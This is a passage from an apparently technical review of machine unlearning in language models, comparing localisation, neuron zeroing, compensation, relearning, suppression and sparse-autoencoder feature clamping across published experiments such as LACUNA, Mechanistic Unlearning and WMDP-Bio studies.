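Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues tested three standard methods. AlphaEdit rewrites output weights in a few feed-forward layers while trying to protect other facts. MemFlex is the gradient-based method from the EMNLP comparison. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference. Boglioni and colleagues also built OracleGrad, which is given the location of the weights reserved for the forget set and updates only those weights. Its training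 objective is gradient difference, a baseline in the tests of MIP-Editor.

Their localisation score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget set's reserved region shows more sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so chance is 0.5. They calculated the score in several ways, using the size of each weight's change or how far it reversed the original learning, and reported the most favourable result for each unlearning method. The table gives results for email addresses. The forget and retain columns give the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

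| Method | Forget, 1B | Retain, 1B | Localisation, 1B | Forget, 7B | Retain, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

SimNPO made the smaller model forget much of the data, but its localisation score was barely above chance. It may still have changed the reserved weights, because a method that changes all weights by a similar amount also scores about 0.5.

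OracleGrad scores high by design, because it can change only the reserved weights. If the score depended only on the size of each change, 0.915 would mean that about 17% of those weights had not changed.

OracleGrad removed almost all of the targeted knowledge and did little damage to the model's other abilities. In the 7B model, it lowered the MMLU score by at most 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by 25 to 31, depending on the type of data. On emails, MemFlex left the same model with very little confidence in the answers it was meant to retain. The model's top guesses were still right, which makes MemFlex appear to match OracleGrad, but the average probability of the full retained answers had fallen to 0.0%, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad.

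The retain set was easier to protect than it would be in many real cases. Some methods struggled when the forget and retain sets contained the same type of data, so Boglioni and colleagues always used different types, such as emails to forget and licence numbers to keep. With that split, a model could do well by losing the ability to give any email address.

To test whether the removed data would come back, the researchers trained each unlearned model on personal data about other people, then asked for each person's removed details 200 times, counting a detail as leaked if any attempt recovered it. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked the emails of many of the 100 people, SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted leakage as well as OracleGrad did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, although its localisation score was 0.500.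 Good localisation therefore went with low leakage on emails, but a method could resist leakage without it.

### What separates the two experiments

The studies seem to disagree about the value of knowing a location, but they tested it under different conditions.

| | EMNLP experiment | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Output vectors of neurons | Individual weights |
| Region holding the forget set | 10% of output vectors | 15% of eligible weights |
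| Where the retain set was learned | Throughout the model | In separate reserved weights |
| Retain data used in unlearning | No | Yes, by OracleGrad and SimNPO |
| Comparison for the known region | Random region of equal size | Other unlearning methods |
| Test after further training | No | Yes |

The most important difference between the experiments is what they compared. Boglioni and colleagues did not run OracleGrad on a random region of equal size or without restricting it to a region, so its advantage over SimNPO could come from the location, the smaller number of trainable weights, the training objective or the settings. The EMNLP experiment varied only the location, and the effect of location disappeared.

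Where each model learned the retain set may also matter. In LACUNA, knowing the location protects retained knowledge by design, because changing only the forget set's weights doesn't change the weights reserved for the retained people. In the EMNLP experiment, training on the retain set had updated every parameter, including those later trained on the forget set. Training the known region could therefore damage retained knowledge, as training any other region could.

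The results are compatible if unlearning in a random region can hide knowledge as effectively as unlearning in the correct region can erase it, and only further training exposes the difference. Neither study establishes this. Doing so would require combining the EMNLP experiment's random region with LACUNA's leakage test.

### What carries over to zeroing

Both studies retrained weights rather than zeroing neurons. Zeroing is much more limited because it can remove a neuron's contribution but can't create a new one that cancels a fact stored elsewhere. In the example above, zeroing neuron B leaves the fact in place, although retraining B hides it. The success of retraining random regions therefore doesn't suggest that zeroing random neurons would work. That success does support Chang and colleagues' objection to judging a choice of neurons by retraining them, which also applies to SIMU, KLUE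 and MIP-Editor.

Zeroing neurons would be imprecise even if the storage location were known exactly. In the EMNLP experiment, returning the known output vectors to their values before training on the forget set would restore the earlier model exactly, but zeroing them would also delete everything those 46,000 neurons did before that training. In LACUNA, each neuron contains randomly scattered reserved weights, and in most layers about 15% of these weights hold the forget set. No small group of neurons contains the data, so a search for one would fail even though the experimenters know where every relevant weight is.

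### Lookup layers and extraction layers

The success of unlearning may depend more on which stage of recall it targets than on how accurately the fact is located. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides the recall of a fact into two stages. In the lookup stage, feed-forward layers add facts about a subject to the model's internal state. In the extraction stage, later components retrieve the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. If unlearning disrupts only extraction, the fact may still reach the output by another route.

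"Mechanistic Unlearning: Robust Knowledge Unlearning and Editing via Mechanistic Localization" tests unlearning in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using facts about which sports 1,567 athletes play. To find the layers where the models look up these facts, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so the researchers trained only the feed-forward layers in that range to unlearn the facts. They compared this method with choosing components by their effect on the answer, measured either by causal tracing or by attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients.

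In one experiment, the models had to forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns give accuracy on the original type of prompt, and the third shows results on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten facts.

| Components trained | Forget | Retain | Forget, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
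| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Training the components chosen by attribution patching made the models get every original prompt wrong, but they still answered more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the lookup layers removed the fact in both forms. Its advantage over training the whole model was much smaller, and both methods left accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. The experiment is stronger evidence that the other two rankings were poor ways to choose components than that the lookup layers are uniquely good ones to train.

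Unlearning in random components failed even on the original prompts, unlike unlearning in the random regions of the EMNLP experiment. One reason may be that Guo and colleagues randomly selected whole attention and feed-forward components, whereas the EMNLP region was spread across many thousands of neurons. Guo and colleagues also reused the training settings from the components chosen by causal tracing, which may not have suited the random components.

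In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught the models false sports for selected athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes. Accuracy on the other half recovered to as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, but only to about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Training the whole model or random components worked about as well as editing the lookup layers. The test was uninformative on CounterFact, a collection of general facts, because no version recovered more than 7%.

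Results from classifiers trained on the internal states partly explain the difference. After edits guided by causal tracing, the classifiers could still predict the true sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. The true sport was least detectable after edits to the lookup layers.

Guo and colleagues also tested a form of zeroing, in which they trained masks to switch off individual weights and leave the rest unchanged. Among masks of equal size, those confined to the lookup layers produced forgetting that held up better when tested with multiple-choice questions. A mask that could switch off weights anywhere in the model removed about 6 million, including 1.3% of those in the attention heads used for extraction but only 0.10% of those in the lookup layers.

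Knowledge-neuron scores, neuron paths and learned masks also select neurons by their effect on the answer, so they may favour neurons that extract a fact over neurons that supply it. The concentration of BERT's knowledge neurons in the top layers would fit this explanation, although Guo and colleagues did not test BERT.

### The choice of layer

Ko and colleagues compared locations by training equally large sets of layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They ranked the feed-forward layers by causal tracing and used NPO to remove facts about people, without a retain set or the extra training on visible details. They then measured the share of answers that still revealed the true fact.

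| Layers trained | Forget | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| Feed-forward, largest tracing effect | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| Feed-forward, middle of the ranking | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Feed-forward, smallest tracing effect | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Feed-forward, random | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention, around the largest effect | 74.0% | 76.5% |

Only the top-ranked feed-forward layers combined substantial forgetting with good retention. Training random layers destroyed the model's answers about everyone. This was a single run, and the random set may have included the first two layers, which Ko and colleagues excluded from their own selection.

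The contrast with the EMNLP experiment may arise because a random 10% of neurons includes some from nearly every layer, while a random set of whole layers can miss the useful layers and disrupt others that the model depends on. The choice of layers can therefore matter a great deal even if the choice of neurons does not.

Ko and colleagues also repeated the ranking for four other groups of 25 people, and the best layers varied little. Three groups gave the same top seven layers, and the fourth differed by one. The ranking seems to show where this model handles facts about people in general, but little about where it stores facts about any one person. Hase and colleagues similarly found that the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing result for an individual fact.

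The researchers removed knowledge from LLaVA in two steps, first the facts it gave in response to names, then those it gave in response to faces. Using different layers for each step helped preserve the model's text answers about the retained people. Afterward, 34% of these answers were correct, close to the original 36%, compared with 18% when both steps trained the whole language model.

Ko and colleagues' full method also resisted relearning. When they retrained Qwen on some of the forgotten people, correct answers about the others rose by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 8.7 after NPO on the whole language model. The rise was smaller even though the full method had removed more knowledge, so more could have returned. But the method also included the training on visible details, and they did not test relearning with other sets of layers, so the choice of layers may not fully explain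 the resistance.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that feed-forward circuits tend to stay in the same place during further training, so a location found before that training remains useful. This is one reason why targeting carefully chosen components might work well for removing facts.

The part of a model that stores a fact may not be the best place to remove it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained 36 sets of invented facts into known parts of a model. A storage score identified the right part almost perfectly, with an accuracy measure of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance. But the part where the model had learned the facts was the better place to remove them in only 17 of the 36 cases. Training a LoRA update gave the better result in 35 cases.

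Qian and colleagues therefore proposed scoring each neuron's output weights by what a small unlearning step would do to them:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting, R is the predicted damage to retained knowledge, P is the predicted damage to other protected behaviour, and N is the predicted change on neutral text. A neuron with F = 0.6, R = 0.2, P = 0.1 and N = 0.5 scores about 0.8. If R rises to 0.6, the score falls to zero, however much of the unwanted knowledge the neuron holds.

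On LACUNA, this method beat the selected alternatives in all six comparisons using NPO or SimNPO when it had the option to revise its selection during training. With the objective that OracleGrad uses, several fixed selections did better. The best neurons to select also depended on the unlearning objective. On questions based on TOFU, equally large selections for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their neurons, although the knowledge to be removed was the same.

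## How a model compensates for zeroed neurons and relearns

Knowledge that a model seemed to lose can survive or return in three ways. Other components may compensate for the zeroed neurons while the model processes the same prompt, later training may teach the knowledge again, or the unlearning method may have suppressed the answer without removing its source. Compensation and relearning can occur after zeroing alone, while suppression occurs mainly when a method also retrains weights.

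### Compensation within a single run

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, they disabled one attention or feed-forward layer at a time by replacing its output at the last token with the same layer's output on other prompts.

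Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is disabled and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, because disabling a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output.

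When McGrath and colleagues disabled a layer, later layers offset part of the damage. In the examples they show, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual after they disabled an earlier attention layer. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Disabling a middle layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would then lower it by only about 0.3.

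This figure is for whole layers whose outputs were replaced, so it may not hold for zeroed neurons. Earlier researchers had suggested that dropout causes such compensation, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout.

### Why a removal test understates a neuron's role

A removal test measures a neuron's total effect, which is how much the model's output changes after the rest of the network has responded. Suppose neuron A adds 2.0 to the answer's logit, and later components restore 80% of that when A is zeroed. Neuron B adds 1.0, and nothing replaces it. Zeroing A lowers the logit by 0.4 and zeroing B lowers it by 1.0, so the test ranks B first even though A contributes twice as much in normal use. The exact knowledge-neuron score also measures the total effect, so it has the same flaw.

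The total effect of zeroing neurons is still the right measure of whether removal worked, since unlearning aims to change what the model can do afterward, but it doesn't reliably show where the intact model stores knowledge.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads and looked for compensation, which they call self-repair, on general text. They found it in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was partial, and the amount varied greatly between tokens even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

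Some of this repair was a side effect of normalisation. A transformer divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size before scoring words. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, one head adds 0.5 to it, and removing that head shrinks the vector by 2%. The new logit is 9.5/0.98, or about 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

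Zeroing is especially prone to this problem. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The vector shrank in 91% of cases when they substituted the head's output on other text, and in every case when they substituted zero. Zeroing another head could raise the correct word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word. Some of a fact's apparent resistance to zeroing may therefore come from rescaling rather than from a second copy of the fact.

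Individual feed-forward neurons also contributed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that did the most repair among the 11,008 in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a fixed list of neurons to zero would miss much of the compensation.

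### Backups and counterweights

A model can compensate for a zeroed neuron without having a spare copy of the knowledge. Suppose one neuron adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Zeroing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the net loss is 0.3. A backup that added 0.7 after the removal would leave the same net loss, but it would have to be able to produce the answer itself, while the subtracting neuron only reacts to the first neuron's output.

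Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this on neurons in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal, λ, instead of only removing it. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal activations, at λ = 0 their activations no longer distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 they take the values from the opposite statement.

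They then measured how much 81 later units, including neurons and other directions in the weights, contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = c + γλ

The constant c is the unit's contribution at λ = 0. A negative γ means that the unit supports the verdict more as the original signal weakens. γ was negative for 52 units, while the other 16 weakened along with the signal. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not apply to neurons in general.

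Lines fitted at three intervention strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that compensation occurs when an opposition already present in the intact model fades as its target disappears. The linear fit rules out a backup that switches on suddenly, but not one that grows linearly, such as neuron b in the redundant toy model from the first section, which contributes 1 − a. The better evidence is that the strongest examples in each model opposed the correct verdict before any intervention, whereas b contributes nothing while a is fully active.

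The λ scale also shows how zeroing can insert a misleading value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The neutral value is 4, so an activation of 0 exaggerates the signal for "false". Zeroing this neuron would tend to make the model's verdict worse on the true statement and better on the false one, so averaging over both could make the neuron look unimportant.

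Components often oppose each other even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly reversed the output of the layer before them in five of seven model families. When the researchers removed the earlier layer's output, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the removed output, although they caution that this may have a separate cause from the reversal. GPT-2 lacks this regular reversal but still shows self-repair, so reversal cannot explain all compensation.

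Finding true backups requires scoring components after damaging the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main attention heads and then ranks the others by how much more damage their removal causes than it did before. In the redundant toy model, this would separate neuron b from an irrelevant neuron, whose removal still does no damage once neuron a is gone. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores during pruning for a similar reason.

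### Relearning after pruning

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied what happens when training resumes after pruning. They trained three small language models to label names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by the difference between their average activation on location names and on other words, and zeroed the weights of the top half. These neurons appear to be components of each layer's output vector, not the feed-forward neurons studied in most of the earlier experiments.

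Lo and colleagues then repeated the original training. The table shows the models' F1 scores on all types of name. F1 combines the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of real names found, and a perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and neurons zeroed | Before | After zeroing | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
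| DistilGPT2, location neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability when the researchers zeroed the selected neurons, but regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. In one run, its F1 for location names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then recovered to 0.941. DistilGPT2 lost little when they zeroed its location neurons and considerably more when they zeroed random ones, so the score used to choose neurons did not identify the ones that mattered most to that model.

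In DistilBERT, the concept of location names became more prominent in the middle layers after retraining. Of the neurons with above-median scores for it, the share in the last layer fell from 22.1% to 9.0%, while the share in layer 4 rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. The last layers still had the highest average scores, so the concept had not left them. In GPT-2, the high-scoring neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers. The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret because two tables give different shares of high-scoring neurons in the last layer, 7.0% and 25.8%, for what should be the same unpruned model.

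Neurons that took on the concept during retraining had often responded to related words in the original model. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded strongly to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", then to "Maltese", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus" after two epochs of retraining. By the eighth epoch, "Bronze" was again among the words it responded to most strongly, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is uncertain.

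The return of a concept to other neurons shows that the remaining network could learn it, but not that those neurons already held a copy. The retraining data contained labelled location names, so even a concept stored entirely in the zeroed neurons could have been relearned from them. The recovery was also not clearly faster than ordinary learning, since the original training had taken only three epochs.

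A better test would compare the pruned model with one that had never learned the concept. If the pruned model relearned it faster, something useful must have survived, though this could be general knowledge of language. Researchers can also retrain the pruned model on related material that leaves out the removed facts, as the LACUNA experiments did. This test works best for arbitrary details such as phone numbers, which a model cannot infer from other examples.

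### Suppression mistaken for removal

When unlearning retrains weights, the model can learn to block an answer while leaving its source in place. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, call the units that block the answer "spurious unlearning neurons". Such a neuron could work by cancelling another neuron's output, as in the previous section's example.

To look for suppression, Yang and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence on the unwanted answer as

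influence = activation × slope of the answer's probability

A positive value means the unit supports the answer, and a negative value means it opposes the answer. They calculated this value at every token before and after unlearning, for units in attention and feed-forward layers. For each unit, they took the strongest support and opposition on each example and averaged the changes over the forget set. Erasure should reduce support, while suppression should increase opposition.

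| Invented case | Source neuron | Other neuron | Support lost | Opposition gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.4 | 0 | – | – |
| Erased | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Suppressed | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

In Llama 3.2 3B, most of the standard unlearning methods increased opposition more than they reduced support. With gradient difference, the new opposition appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which tokens exchange information. A search restricted to feed-forward neurons would miss it. However, the measure is only an estimate, like other scores based on a single slope.

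Retraining gave more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues taught the model TOFU's facts about invented authors, had it unlearn 1% of them, then retrained it on a tenth of the removed questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how closely its answers matched the correct ones on ROUGE-L, where random wrong answers score about 20. The model scored 90.4 before unlearning. The last column shows a separate test in which the model was retrained on unrelated instructions.

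| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining on some removed facts | After unrelated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 |
| Preference for refusing (DPO) | 19.6 | 87.4 | 26.6 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 |
| KLUE | 18.7 | 43.7 | 22.2 |
| SSIUU | 17.8 | 31.8 | 21.1 |

After unlearning with DPO or RMU, the model recovered nearly all of the removed answers when it was retrained on a few of the questions. Those questions could not have taught it the other answers, so most of that knowledge must have remained. This is a particular concern for MIP-Editor, which relies on misdirection for most of its forgetting, although Yang and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge could be recovered. KLUE trains only selected feed-forward neurons, but it resisted recovery barely better than gradient difference, so choosing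 which neurons to train did not ensure erasure.

Yang and colleagues' own method, SSIUU, is gradient difference with an added penalty on changes in negative influence, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of limiting suppression. The penalty reduced the recovery of removed knowledge but did not prevent it, which supports the view that suppression is one cause of that recovery.

Retraining on unrelated data recovered little of the removed knowledge on TOFU. Yang and colleagues report more recovery on FaithUn, their test of facts about celebrities, but guessing might explain it. They tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so accuracy started at zero. Each question has three options, so guessing alone would raise accuracy to about 33%. After unrelated retraining, Llama's accuracy was at or below that level for every unlearning method. Retraining on some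 of the removed facts gave stronger results, including 68.4% accuracy after unlearning with plain gradient ascent.

Internal predictions can also reveal suppression. Yang and colleagues used the model's intermediate states to choose between the right answer and a wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, states in some later layers gave the right answer only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring consistently below chance requires some information about the right answer. After unlearning with SSIUU, the rate was close to 50%.

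### Locations that shift during training

Further training can also change which components matter, so a location found beforehand may become a poor guide to where to train. *Navigating by Old Maps* tracks these changes in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. At each stage of training, Chen and colleagues disrupted each connection between weight matrices and measured how much the output changed. They added up how much these effects had changed since training began.

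Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving feed-forward layers. Some connections shifted even when the model already answered every training question correctly, so location can change without the model learning a new skill.

To test whether locating components before training helps, the researchers selected 800 components that mattered for arithmetic and trained only those. This worked no better than training 800 random components. They got better results when they located the components in a copy that had already been trained, then trained those components in the original model. The early selection had therefore missed components that became useful later.

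A similar comparison for unlearning used two tasks. One was to remove biological knowledge, which depends heavily on feed-forward layers. The other was to remove the ability to continue a repeated sequence (such as completing a surname that appeared earlier in the text), which depends more on attention.

| Components trained | Biology, error on forget set | Biology, retained accuracy | Repetition, error on forget set | Repetition, retained accuracy |
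|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located beforehand | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Location helped slightly more with biology than with repetition. For biology, it improved on random selection by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. For repetition, the gains were 0.3 and 0.8 points. This difference fits the greater stability of feed-forward layers, but the advantage was small in both cases.

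These results concern weight matrices, each of which serves thousands of neurons. A matrix could keep the same overall importance while different neurons within it took over particular functions, as neurons did after pruning in Lo and colleagues' models. A list of important neurons could therefore become inaccurate after further training even if the importance of each matrix stayed the same.

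## Other units: learned features and parameters reserved in training

Zeroing a neuron is a precise edit only if the neuron serves one purpose. Many neurons serve several, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Some researchers therefore search trained models for better units than neurons, while others change the training so that they know in advance which neurons to remove.

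### Six concepts in four neurons

In superposition, each concept has its own pattern of activation across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each concept activates a different pair. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts, and each neuron helps represent three. Zeroing neurons 1 and 2 removes the concept that uses that pair but also halves the signal for four of the other five.

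A more selective edit looks for the whole pattern. Let

f = max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1)

When only the unwanted concept is active, the activations are (1, 1, 0, 0) and f is 1. Subtracting f × (1, 1, 0, 0) removes the concept. When only the concept on neurons 1 and 3 is active, f is 0 and nothing changes. The edit can go wrong when several concepts are active together. For example, the concept on neurons 1 and 3 and the concept on neurons 2 and 4 together activate neurons 1 and 2, just as the unwanted concept does, so they trigger the edit when it isn't needed. If the unwanted concept is active together with the one on neurons 1 and 3, f rises to 2 and the edit subtracts too much. These errors do little harm if concepts rarely occur together.

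The unwanted concept is spread across half the neurons in this layer but lies along only one direction. If each pattern covered hundreds of neurons, a top-k curve would fall gradually, as it does for distributed storage, even though one direction held the whole concept.

### Zeroing a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from a model's internal vectors. It approximates a vector h as

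h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_Q v_Q

Each vᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is its activation, which the autoencoder calculates from h. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on active features, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers usually apply the method to the vector that passes between blocks and use many more features than the vector has components. Zeroing feature i means subtracting fᵢvᵢ from h, much as zeroing a neuron removes its output.

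In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that the intact model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 questions for the older model.

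One feature was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. When Farrell and colleagues zeroed it, the model still gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats a probability above 0.99. They then clamped the feature, fixing it at a negative value wherever it was active. At about −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. The edit changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices and did not lower scores on unrelated questions.

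Clamping, like reversing activations in Yona and colleagues' work, does more than remove a signal. If the activation is 5, zeroing subtracts 5v from the model's state, while clamping to −20 subtracts 25v. So the wrong answer doesn't show that the feature stored the knowledge. The evidence that zeroing fails is also limited, because the detailed test covers only one feature and one question.

Farrell and colleagues next clamped 10 to 50 features that were often active on biology texts and rarely active on general ones. In the newer model, this removed about as many answers as representation misdirection (RMU) did. Clamping damaged unrelated multiple-choice answers more than RMU but raised the error on ordinary web text less. RMU also made the older model choose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so some of the model's apparent forgetting may have been a disruption in how it answered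 questions.

To test whether the directions mattered, the researchers clamped a random feature instead whenever a selected feature was active. Forgetting fell substantially in the newer model but not in the older one. In the older model, the selected features may have served only to detect biology, and almost any large disturbance at that point may have been enough to spoil the answer.

### Features as detectors

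Later work relies more on detecting which prompts call for intervention. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, selected features by comparing their average squared activation on the forget and retain sets. For each prompt, their method calculates the share of tokens that activate at least one selected feature. It clamps the features only if this share exceeds a threshold, usually set so that 95% of retain-set texts fall below it.

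The table compares methods on the newer Gemma model, each at its strongest setting that kept at least 99% of the model's score on selected MMLU questions. Both accuracy columns cover only questions that the intact model answered correctly in every ordering of the answer choices.

| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.4% | 99.4% | 7.44 |
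| Negative preference optimisation | 98.0% | 99.4% | 7.29 |
| Clamping by Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Clamping after detection | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

Clamping the features with the detector brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Muhamed and colleagues strongly clamped the same features without the detector, the model lost the hazardous knowledge, but its MMLU accuracy also fell. The MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so they provide little evidence about whether the model kept its harmless knowledge of biology.

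A test on BBC articles was harder because the forget and retain sets came from the same source. The score for knowledge of the forget set fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while the retain score fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. Gradient difference removed almost as much knowledge of the forget set but cut the retain score to 7.8. Detection was less effective against recitation, reducing that score only from 21.2 to 11.8.

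Muhamed and colleagues also retrained the models on the WMDP-Bio questions themselves. The model unlearned with RMU improved quickly and eventually outscored an ordinary model given the same retraining. An ordinary model with the detector and clamping added after retraining recovered slowly. When clamping was active during retraining, accuracy stayed near chance for about six passes through the data. This protection works only if attackers cannot switch off the clamping, because the original weights still contain the knowledge.

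*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses features to recognise text related to the forget set, rather than clamping them, and then makes the model answer "I don't know." The method kept MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original, but it doesn't test whether removing a feature removes knowledge.

Other methods use features to guide changes to the weights. *CRISP* (2025) trains a model to suppress features that are more active on the target texts than on the retain set. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses feature directions to limit how training can change the weights.

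### Why one person is harder than biology

A request to forget one person needs a much narrower feature than a request to forget biology. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, argue that ordinary autoencoders tend to miss such features because of how they are trained. If the concepts vary independently, the error of the approximation is

E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …

Here Eⱼ is the energy of concept j, meaning the average squared size of its contribution to the model's state, and Cⱼ is the share of that energy that the autoencoder captures. In one layer of a small Qwen model, the three main directions of background variation had about 329 times the energy of the three main directions left in the forget set after removing the background. With energies of 329 and 1, capturing one more percentage point of the background lowers the error by 3.29, while capturing the entire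 target concept lowers it by only 1.

Zehavi and colleagues therefore added a second training goal. They rewrote the facts about each fictional TOFU author in many ways and trained the autoencoder to give these versions similar features, distinct from those of other text. They then divided each feature's average activity on the author's texts by its average activity on background text, which gave a score similar to the ratio used in selective pruning. The five highest-scoring features for each author averaged 1.9 in an ordinary autoencoder and 24.5 in the new one.

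Subtracting the ordinary features reduced knowledge of the authors but substantially damaged other abilities. The new features gave results competitive with RMU and gradient difference in three small models. The training objective uses the forget set directly, so the new features may be good at telling authors apart without being the units in which the model stored its knowledge of them. The method also leaves the weights unchanged. In *SoK*, a review of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class feature editing as suppression, along with pruning parameters located after training.

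Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, look for the unit in the weights instead. They define the part of a weight matrix W that serves a target concept as

W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ measure how large the target and reference inputs are along each direction, and † denotes a generalised inverse. If the target inputs have a total squared size of 9 along one direction and the reference inputs have 1, and that direction is independent of the others, the formula assigns nine-tenths of the weights' effect along it to the target, and subtracting W⁺ removes that share.

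In an image classifier with ten classes, subtracting one class's component lowered accuracy on that class and left accuracy on the others stable. But the formula depends only on the inputs to each layer. Like selective pruning's activity ratio, it can assign weights to a concept because the concept's inputs are distinctive, even if those weights don't hold the relevant knowledge.

### Neurons reserved for memorised examples

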